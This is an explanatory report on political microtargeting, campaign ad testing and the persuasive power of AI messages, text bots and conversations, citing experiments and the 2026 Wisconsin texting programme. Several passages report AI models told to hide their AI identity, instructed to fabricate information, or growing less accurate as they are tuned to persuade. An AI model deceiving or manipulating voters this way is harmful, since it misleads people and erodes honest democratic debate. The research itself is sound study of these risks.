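In 2022, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, publishing the results in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). According to MIT News, they began with more than 23,000 people, who either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video ads about it. Some ads supported the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration bill, and others opposed universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.

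The researchers used the responses to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on which people. They then randomly assigned more than 5,000 participants to see the basic information, a random ad, the ad with the best overall result, or the ad the model picked for someone with their traits. Choosing ads by one trait, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall ad. If the best overall ad raised support by 5 points, choosing by party would raise it by 8.5. Using more traits, up to four, brought no further gain.

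One likely reason is that each extra trait divides the test data into smaller groups. If 1,000 people see an ad, about 333 belong to each of three party groups, and the margin of error for support in each group is about 5 points. If the modeller also splits them by sex and three age bands, each group has about 56 people and a margin of 13 points, so an ad may appear to work best in a group only by chance. Party may also already capture most of the differences in how people respond. Either way, a campaign could get the benefit without collecting detailed personal data.

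The benefit of targeting depended heavily on the issue. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024) reports that on immigration the targeted ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, which implies a smaller gain on basic income. In a second experiment, the researchers showed different people ads about different issues, all of which pushed opinion to the left. Targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested ad, but it clearly beat showing untested ads.

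Even the targeting that worked relied on a large test, which is hard to repeat throughout a campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company can see who bought its product and keep improving its targeting, but that reliable information about attitudes and votes is much harder to get.

In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa simulated a targeted campaign on 28 October 2020, six days before the presidential election. About 1,400 people each saw one of five real anti-Biden ads, chosen at random. A random forest trained on their reactions then predicted which ad would leave a person with the lowest opinion of Biden, given that person's traits. Another 845 people each saw the ad the model picked for them based on nine traits, including age, race, state and party.

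On average, the targeted ads worked no better than random ones. But among people who identified with neither party and had not yet voted, targeting increased the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. These were two of nine comparisons (three outcomes in three partisan groups), and the result for voting intention was no longer significant under another standard method.

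This experiment also compared targeted ads with randomly assigned ones, so running only the best of the five might have worked as well. Jacobs-Harukawa calculated that 98% of the gain among these unaligned voters came from better matching rather than from showing the stronger ads more often, but that doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had seen the strongest ad. The choice of ads also favoured targeting, because Jacobs-Harukawa picked five that clearly suited different audiences and seemed unlikely to produce an overall winner.

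### Writing to each voter with a language model

A language model can write a new message for every voter, using the kinds of facts in a voter file, rather than pick the closest fit from five ads. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to test this on 8,587 people in the United States. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument about one of four policy issues, using up to nine of these facts, none of them, or false ones.

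The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points compared with reading nothing, and the generic messages moved it by 6.2. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3.6 points worse for tailoring to 0.8 points better, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely. Each additional fact increased the effect by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people regardless of their traits. GPT-4's picture of what each group believes may also have been inaccurate or stereotyped. Participants were slightly more likely to identify the tailored messages as AI-written, although the researchers had told GPT-4 to hide its identity and the tailoring.

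*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in May 2024 with about 1,800 people each. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to their traits and beliefs, and others had a six-turn conversation. Most treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored messages were not clearly better than the generic ones. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from tailoring.

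Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did find a small benefit, in three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models. They tried three kinds of personalisation:

- They gave the language model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it.
- They trained language models on data that included participants' opinions and personal details.
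- They trained a separate model to choose, from several possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that particular person.

Across the pooled results, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of the three methods added more than 1 point. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, so 0.43 points is a gain of about 5%. Even without personal data, a model could respond to what the participant wrote during the conversation, which may have left less for personalisation to add.

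Other researchers have tailored messages to personality. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that British participants rated real political ads as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness to experience, a trait that describes how much a person seeks out novelty. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads to suit people with high or low openness. Matching had less than half as much effect with ChatGPT's ads as with the originals, and its effect with GPT-3's ads narrowly missed statistical significance. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the same group (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tried pop-up warnings about personality-tailored ads, but the tailored ads still had a persuasive advantage.

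Simchon and colleagues estimated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match between an ad and a person's personality would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad passed the midpoint of a five-point scale, not if they changed their opinion or vote. Stafford replotted the data in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and found that ratings differed much more from one ad to another than between good and bad personality matches. A campaign with these ads would therefore have gained more by finding the best one than by matching ads to personalities.

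### Why the results differ

Whether tailoring appears to work can depend on what it is compared with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' results on support for NATO, tailored messages moved opinion by 5.6 points, messages tailored to false facts about the reader by 1.0, and generic messages by 8.4. The tailored messages did significantly better than the mistailored ones but significantly worse than the generic ones.

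| Experiment | How the message was matched | Compared with | Outcome | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, first experiment | Model chose a tested ad | Best single ad | Policy opinion | About 70% more effective |
| Tappin and colleagues, second experiment | Model chose a tested ad | Best single ad | Policy opinion | No gain |
| Jacobs-Harukawa | Model chose one of five ads | Random ad | View of Biden, voting intention | Gain among unaligned voters only |
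| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 wrote a message | Generic GPT-4 message | Policy opinion | No gain |
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 wrote a message | Generic GPT-4 message | Policy opinion | No clear gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Personal data for the conversation | Conversation without the data | Policy opinion | 0.43 points |
| Simchon and colleagues | ChatGPT rewrote ads | Worse personality match | Rated persuasiveness | Small gain |

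The method of matching also matters. Tappin and colleagues' model learned from thousands of people's responses to the actual ads, whereas GPT-4 inferred from its general training what would appeal to a given group. The studies measured different outcomes, too. Simchon and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions, so the ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those attitudes or intentions.

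The positive and null results are compatible because the 0.43-point gain lies within the confidence interval from Hackenburg and Margetts' null result and is far too small for Argyle and colleagues to have detected. Hackenburg and Margetts said in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they expected other experiments to find advantages from AI personalisation.

The useful comparison for a campaign is between tailored messages and its best generic message. The only large gain over the generic message came from choosing among tested ads, and it disappeared in the second experiment. Most of these experiments used traits that participants had reported themselves, whereas campaigns have to rely on voter files, which listed the correct party for only 67% of people in the Pew test.

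### Testing many ads

If most voters respond best to the same message, a campaign mainly needs to find out which message that is. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 using Swayable, a company that tests ads in online surveys. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 ads or an unrelated public service video, then answered questions about the candidates, such as how likely they were to vote for them.

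The researchers had access to every Swayable experiment of this kind, so campaigns could not hide disappointing results. Four of the eight authors had a financial interest in Swayable, which benefits if campaigns value testing. They gave the raw data to the other four for independent analysis, though one of them, Hewitt, had worked for the company in 2020.

The average ad increased support by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Measured effects vary partly by chance. After removing this noise, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the true effects was typically about half the average effect. An ad one standard deviation above average would be about 50% more persuasive than an average ad.

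Those ads are very hard to identify in advance. Research assistants recorded whether each ad was positive or negative, who delivered the message, what emotions it appealed to, and many other features. Almost none of these consistently predicted success. The one exception was "pushiness", or how forcefully an ad told viewers what to think. Pushier ads improved opinions of the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but didn't have a consistent advantage in winning votes. The assistants also often disagreed about which ads were pushy.

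Stafford describes a study by Broockman and colleagues in which political practitioners were no better than the public at predicting which messages would persuade people. The practitioners also disagreed with one another.

Campaigns increasingly test their ads. The research company Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 most competitive House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 most competitive in 2022. These figures probably understate how common testing has become, because they leave out campaigns that used Swayable's competitors.

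### What a better ad is worth

Testing uses money that a campaign could otherwise spend on showing its ads. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to make, that each survey respondent costs $2.50, and that an average ad wins one net vote for every $200 spent on showing it. A simple formula gives a rough idea of whether a test is worthwhile at these prices. Relative to an average ad, the expected effect of the ad that wins the test is

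1 + 0.51 × m × r

where 0.51 is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects divided by their average. The number of standard deviations by which the best of the tested ads typically exceeds the average is m, which is 0.56 for two ads, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. The correlation between an ad's test result and its true effect is r. The table assumes that r is 0.7 with 1,000 respondents per ad and 0.9 with 5,000. The cost covers the survey and every ad after the first, which the campaign would need anyway.

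| Media budget | Ads tested | Respondents per ad | Cost of testing | Effect of winning ad | Votes without test | Votes with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2 | 1,000 | $20,000 | 1.20 | 500 | 480 |
| $1 million | 5 | 1,000 | $72,500 | 1.42 | 5,000 | 6,560 |
| $5 million | 20 | 5,000 | $535,000 | 1.86 | 25,000 | 41,460 |

The small campaign loses about 20 votes because the test uses a fifth of its budget. The $1 million campaign gains about 1,560 votes, and the $5 million campaign about 16,460. Hewitt and colleagues ran more detailed simulations that searched for the best number of ads and respondents, and found similar gains of 1,581 and 15,197 votes. They concluded that campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million should spend roughly 10% to 13% of that money on testing.

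These gains depend on how much the ads' true effects differ. For vote choice in 2020, the standard deviation of those effects was only about 40% of the average effect, which would reduce the $1 million campaign's gain to roughly 1,000 votes. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the data were consistent with no true differences between ads' effects on vote choice.

### Ads made with AI

Most of the small campaign's testing cost is the $15,000 for a second ad. If AI cut that to $1,000, the same test would gain the campaign about 65 votes instead of losing it 20, provided the AI-made ad was as persuasive as an ordinary one.

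Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund, tested whether AI could save money without making ads less persuasive. For its *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024), agencies produced 15 short video and image ads about abortion, using four levels of AI assistance. In August 2024, the fund tested the ads against a placebo in surveys of 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states. It concluded that AI-assisted ads could match human-made ones, but not consistently, and that AI didn't always save time or money. Results improved as agencies used more AI, and the fund found no backlash against the use of AI.

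The fund invests in campaign technology, so it stands to benefit if campaigns adopt these tools. The experiment also had too few ads to separate the effect of AI from the quality of particular ads. It tested 15 ads across four levels of AI use, or about four ads per level. If their effects varied as much as those of the presidential ads in Hewitt and colleagues' data, the averages for two levels would typically differ by about 0.24 points by chance, more than a quarter of an average presidential ad's effect. The agencies' skill could also explain part of the pattern, since the fund noted that teams with more AI expertise had an advantage.

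The fund ran this test before several of the tools available in 2026 existed, so the results are a poor guide to how AI-made ads perform now. They are stronger evidence that campaigns should test AI-made ads before running them, as they would any other ads.

### From a survey to an election

In all these experiments, people saw a message because it was part of a survey, and they answered questions soon afterwards without hearing from the other side. During a campaign, voters can skip an ad, forget it before election day, or see an opponent's reply an hour later.

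Ads have far smaller effects in ordinary life than in surveys. Suppose a campaign pays $30 for every 1,000 views of an ad. Showing it 10,000 times costs $300, which wins 1.5 votes at $200 per vote. If the ad had the 1.2-point effect that Hewitt and colleagues measured in surveys, 10,000 viewers would produce at least 120 votes.

A test can still identify the best ad if every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations rely on this assumption, which they say nobody appears to have tested. In several earlier studies, policy ads that did better in one survey also tended to do better six months later, which is some evidence that rankings are stable. But most voters might still skip an ad that persuades people who have to watch it.

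A field experiment comparing many ads could settle the question, but it would be extremely expensive. Kalla and Broockman's review of field experiments included only one published experiment on candidates' television ads, and it was too small to compare ads.

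## Running AI text conversations with voters

Voters can reply to mass texts, unlike ads, but campaigns have often lacked the staff to respond. Carroll (2026), in *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, argues that handling replies has become the harder part of a texting programme. Tom Carroll runs Convos, which sells campaigns an AI system for this purpose.

In 2024 the progressive group Tech for Campaigns used language models only to sort and prioritise messages to a text hotline, according to *Democratic campaigns expand use of AI tools for outreach and fundraising*. By 2026 several vendors offered bots that write and send replies.

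### How a programme works

The campaign first chooses voters whose mobile numbers it may legally text. It could text supporters with low turnout scores and offer to answer questions about voting, or text likely voters with middling support scores and try to persuade them, though many in the second group may already have made up their minds.

In almost all cases, a person writes the opening text and the AI takes over once the voter replies, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR's Javaid (2026) in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Convos advises clients to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, because the aim is to get a reply rather than a click on a link.

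The campaign also has to decide whose voice the bot uses. Some vendors make bots sound like the candidate, while others present them as virtual assistants. Messages in the candidate's voice may feel more personal, but any mistake in them looks like the candidate's own statement.

Some states require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a bot is texting. Elsewhere, campaigns can choose. Convos encourages its clients to disclose the bot, and its co-founder Andrew Missey said in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting with an AI, though he called this evidence anecdotal. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly sells ordinary texting software, told NPR that a disclaimer makes AI texting more ethical but defeats its original purpose. A campaign could test whether a disclaimer changes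 the reply rate by randomly varying the opening text. If 1% of people reply without a disclaimer and 0.9% with one, the campaign would need about 148,000 people per version to detect the difference reliably.

To answer questions, the bot needs material such as the candidate's biography, policies and events. The software probably gives an existing language model the approved passages relevant to the voter's question and instructs it to answer only from them. CBS News likewise describes the bots as language models loaded with campaign-approved material. Vendors often say they "train" a bot on this material, but one candidate's website contains far too little text to teach a model to write. Carroll told NPR that Convos replies within 30 seconds, in any language.

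The campaign should decide in advance which messages go to a person. The obvious ones are threats, signs of a personal crisis, questions from journalists, and anything the approved material doesn't cover. If a programme has 500 conversations a day and passes on 5% of them, staff have 25 a day to handle. Staff also need to see these messages quickly, since a voter who asks about a polling place at 7 p.m. on election day can't wait until morning.

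Finally, the software records what voters said. It might add "worried about rent" to a woman's row in the voter file, so that a canvasser can raise housing when visiting her. It can also count the most common questions and complaints across all conversations. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that "we're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". But the people who reply may differ greatly from those who don't. If only 1% of the list replied and 30% of them mentioned schools, the campaign doesn't know how many voters on the list care about schools. A poll of a few hundred randomly chosen people would be a better guide.

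### Who used it in 2026

Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target, according to Javaid. Akillion, which lets clients run their own bots, said many of its customers were running for office. Vendors told NPR that their clients preferred not to go public, both to protect their methods and because they didn't know how voters would react. The campaigns named in news reports may therefore be unusual.

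One of those is the House campaign of Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat who is wary of AI. He told CBS News that using the bots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and that he saw them as another way to make people feel "seen and listened to". Some other campaigns used the bots to try to change voters' minds.

Santalucia said 5% to 10% of the people Vector Political texts reply, 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, and some talk to the bot for hours. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. That is lower than the reply rate, but both figures could be right if Vector texted many people more than once or doesn't count short replies such as "stop" as conversations. A campaign comparing vendors would need to ask each one what it counts as a conversation.

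Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, told NPR that AI texting might help with turnout but that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who was getting up to five political texts a day, said she would have no idea who was behind an AI, even if it claimed to give her good information.

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

The best-documented deployment came before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election on 7 April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The first message introduced a "virtual assistant" that could answer questions about Taylor's record. The group said that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9%, replied, as Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with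 AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the conversations took place over less than three weeks.

Neither outlet reports what the programme cost. If each text cost 5 cents, 1.1 million texts would cost $55,000. Spending that on ads would gain 275 net votes at $200 each, the price that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for an average ad. A voter who switches from the opponent adds two net votes, so to match the ads, the bot would have needed to win over about 140 of the opponent's voters, or 1.4% of 10,000 conversations.

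People could have handled this workload too. Ten thousand conversations in 20 days is 500 a day, which at five minutes each would take about 42 hours of work, or roughly five full-time staff. The AI's advantage was probably greater in the first hour after a mass text, when many replies arrive together.

Defend Our Courts said the bot would help voters make an informed decision, but the group supplied all the information behind the bot's answers. A bot like this could answer every question accurately and still mislead by leaving things out. Taylor's campaign said it could not control outside groups and that voters should examine the candidates independently. If a group's bot says something false about the candidate it supports, voters may not distinguish the group from the candidate's campaign.

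Taylor's easy win is not evidence that the bot worked. By late March, Taylor and her allies had spent more than $5.6 million on ads and turnout, about 15 times as much as the side supporting her conservative opponent, Maria Lazar, according to WisPolitics (2026). About 1.5 million people voted, as Pirlot (2026) reports in *Voter turnout in Wisconsin Supreme Court elections in the past decade*. Even if 10,000 conversations had each switched a vote from Lazar to Taylor, the margin would have changed by only about 1.3 percentage points. The texts might also have influenced people who didn't reply, but no one can separate that influence from everything else in the race by looking at the election result.

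The group could have left a random half of its list untexted and compared turnout in the two halves. With 1.1 million people, it could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.26 percentage points. But the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the opening text, because so few people replied. If a conversation made people 5 points more likely to vote, turnout across everyone texted would rise by only about 0.05 points.

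To isolate the effect of the conversations, the software could wait for each person's first reply, then randomly assign half the people to a conversation and send the other half a link to the candidate's website. With 10,000 people, a comparison of turnout records could reliably detect a difference as small as about 2.8 points. Measuring persuasion would require a survey, and if only a fifth of them answered it, the group could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 points or more. Researchers have measured larger effects from AI conversations, but among people who agreed to take part in a study.

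### What ordinary texts achieve

Ordinary texts raise turnout slightly. Before the 2018 midterms, researchers working with the nonprofit Vote.org randomly assigned about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states to receive texts or not, then looked up who had voted. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. The effect was 3 points in the 2006 experiment that Imai and Strauss analysed, but that experiment involved only newly registered people, and such texts were rare at the time.

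The researchers also varied the wording and timing. Some messages asked people to add the election to their calendar or tell their friends, and others reminded them that voting records are public. In 13 states with widespread early voting, texts that only encouraged early voting led people to vote sooner but didn't increase the number who voted. Katherine Haenschen, one of the researchers, said effective texts had to mention Election Day and refer to the social side of voting.

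Texts are cheap enough that they can be worth sending even if their effect is small. At 5 cents per text, texting 1,000 people once costs $50. If that produces 2.5 extra voters, each one costs $20. If 90% of the extra voters support the candidate and the rest support the opponent, each net vote costs $25. Texts may be less effective now than they were in 2018, because campaigns greatly expanded their use of them in 2020 and phones have since begun to filter them out of the main inbox.

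In Wisconsin, a 0.25-point effect would have sent about 2,750 more people to the polls. If 55% of them voted for Taylor, she would have gained only 275 net votes. Texting the same number of people who each had a 90% chance of supporting her would have gained her 2,200. Texting undecided voters therefore makes sense mainly if the texts or the conversations also persuade people.

No published field experiment appears to have compared a text that leads to an AI conversation with an ordinary text. A campaign could run one by sending everyone the same opening text and randomly choosing whether people who write back get an AI conversation or a standard reply.

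### AI phone calls

AI phone calls came before AI texting. In December 2023, a bot called Ashley made thousands of calls to likely primary voters on behalf of Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023). *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI political campaign caller* reports that the bot used voters' profiles to steer conversations towards the issues they cared about. The head of Civox, which made the bot, expected its daily calls to reach the tens of thousands by the end of the year.

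Ashley's ability to speak more than 20 languages appealed to the Daniels campaign because the district has a large refugee population, iNFOnews.ca reports. Ashley's developers combined more than 20 AI models but would not disclose the training data, or whether they had used models from companies that restricted political campaigning. A campaign that doesn't know which models a vendor uses can't check whether it is breaking the model companies' rules, or whether one of those companies might cut off the service shortly before an election.

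The next month, New Hampshire residents received robocalls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the state's Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission responded by restricting calls with AI-generated voices. This may be one reason the best-known deployments of 2026 used text.

### Wrong answers, ignored opt-outs and impersonation

Nathan Rifkin, who co-runs the progressive texting company Scale to Win, told NPR that the risks of AI texting outweigh the benefits. He worried about false information and about voters leading a bot to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. A screenshot of such a reply could reach far more people than the campaign texted.

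Limiting a bot to approved material reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The material may be out of date, or the model may fill a gap with something plausible from its general training. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots made for the general public were still getting voting facts wrong the day before the 2026 midterms. Campaign bots have a narrower job, so their error rate could be quite different.

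Even a 0.5% error rate would give voters 200 wrong answers across 10,000 conversations with four answers each. If staff read 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. For questions about where, when and how to vote, a fixed reply with a link to the election office would be safer.

Opt-outs can fail when voters use their own words. Any texting program can recognise "STOP", but the software has to interpret a message like "wrong number, she died in May". Missey says Convos honours opt-outs and can detect from context when someone wants the texts to end. Neither NPR's July report nor Wisconsin Public Radio's describes a case in which a bot kept texting after an opt-out. If 3% of 1.1 million people asked to stop and the software missed 1% of those requests, 330 people could get more texts. The campaign also has to pass each opt-out on to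 its other texting vendors, or they will soon text the person again.

Some political actors have already used AI to impersonate opponents. In October 2024, two long-shot challengers to Representative Don Beyer of Virginia debated an AI avatar of him live after he declined to attend, according to *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*. In November 2025, the Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, released a deepfake ad in which Senator Jon Ossoff appeared to say he had only seen a farm on Instagram, Axios reports. An impostor could also use a text bot to pose as a candidate and give each voter a different false answer. Voters would have little protection because they can't tell from an unfamiliar number who sent a text, and the real campaign might not find out until someone sent it a screenshot.

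## How far AI conversations change opinions and behaviour

No campaign appears to have published a field experiment on its text bot, so most evidence on how well AI conversations persuade comes from survey experiments with paid participants. In these experiments, a conversation of around ten minutes often changes opinions more than a campaign ad or a typed conversation with a skilled person does. But most of the effect fades within months, and unpaid people are much harder to persuade to have the conversation at all.

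### Conversations about candidates

Two large studies appeared in December 2025. For one of them, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, talked with an AI that argued for one of them, and then rated it again. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the AIs to avoid facts and evidence.

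| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap when the AI avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Each gap is the difference between people who talked with one candidate's AI and people who talked with the other's, so the effect of one AI compared with no conversation is probably about half as large.

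The US effects were the smallest, presumably because most people already had firm views about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect". The pro-Harris AI had a larger effect on likely Trump voters, moving them 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports this shift and puts it at about four times the effect of tested ads. The ad figures came from earlier experiments with different participants, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

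Changes in voting intentions followed the same pattern. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after they talked with the pro-Harris AI, and the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and, when the AI could use facts, 7.2 points for Pierre Poilievre.

Lin and colleagues found much larger effects on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked with an AI arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more favourable to it than those who talked with one arguing for "no". The sample was small, but the result suggests that AI conversations could matter more in obscure contests than in a presidential race.

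Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Voters who text with a campaign's openly partisan bot know this too, but unlike the participants, they aren't paid to continue the conversation.

### Facts and accuracy

In the other December study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from personalisation. They tested 19 language models in the UK on 707 political issues. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Many people may have moved a little without crossing the midpoint, so this doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

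Conversations with a model shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model in one test, and 52% more in another. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but the effects they measured were smaller, and their study could not have reliably detected a 41% gain on them.

Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most successful of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an AI told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies based on moral appeals or on the listening techniques that canvassers use did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

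Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How developers trained a model after that first stage could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by about 3 points. The researchers also raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. To do this, their software generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

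Many of the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Overall, automated fact-checking rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI designed to persuade as much as possible would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for the average AI in the study.

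The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign that can supply enough true facts may therefore lose little persuasive power by insisting on accuracy. But a bot that can use only a short list of approved facts will probably persuade less than the AIs in these experiments.

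Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the AI was less accurate when it argued for right-wing positions. This happened even though Lin and colleagues had told it to be truthful.

### AI against campaign ads

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI conversations with real campaign ads in the same experiment, which is fairer than comparing results from separate studies. The Yale researchers recruited about 13,000 Americans in August 2025. Some watched a 30- to 60-second ad arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the issue with a leading model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI.

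The ad raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 points, and the AI conversations raised it by an average of 20.3. On a second issue, the AI conversations raised the share who opposed a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault stopped the ad from playing, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study and adjusted for differences between the participants.

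The earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found that older Claude models and human persuasion had similar effects in two experiments. The newer models may have done better partly because they wrote more. The AI wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in August 2025, up from 281 in the earlier comparison with short ads. Most people take two or three minutes to read 614 words, so participants also spent several times as long on the AI's arguments as on the ad.

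In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Telling the models to use facts and evidence had worked best in the UK, but it did not help overall in this test. Claude and Grok did somewhat better with that instruction, while GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0.

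The researchers analysed 4,790 of the conversations and found no clear link between how much people changed their minds and the AI's use of named sources and numbers. People tended to change their minds more when the AI suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. This doesn't prove that suggesting an action is persuasive, because the AI may have suggested one mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

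Facts clearly make some models more persuasive on some issues, but a campaign can't assume they will do the same for its own bot. The campaign would have to test its instructions with the model it plans to use, and again when the vendor changes the model.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns already pay people to talk with voters, so they need to know whether AI persuades better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question with 6,923 people in the UK, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the experiments on opinions, participants exchanged typed messages with an AI or a person for a median of about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them which it was.

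The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. One group was the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

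| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI was more persuasive than every human group. It persuaded 48% of the people who had initially opposed its position, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

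Hackenburg and colleagues then brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could check what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement on their earlier results. The AI in the same experiment still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

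The AI lost that lead when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. At about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

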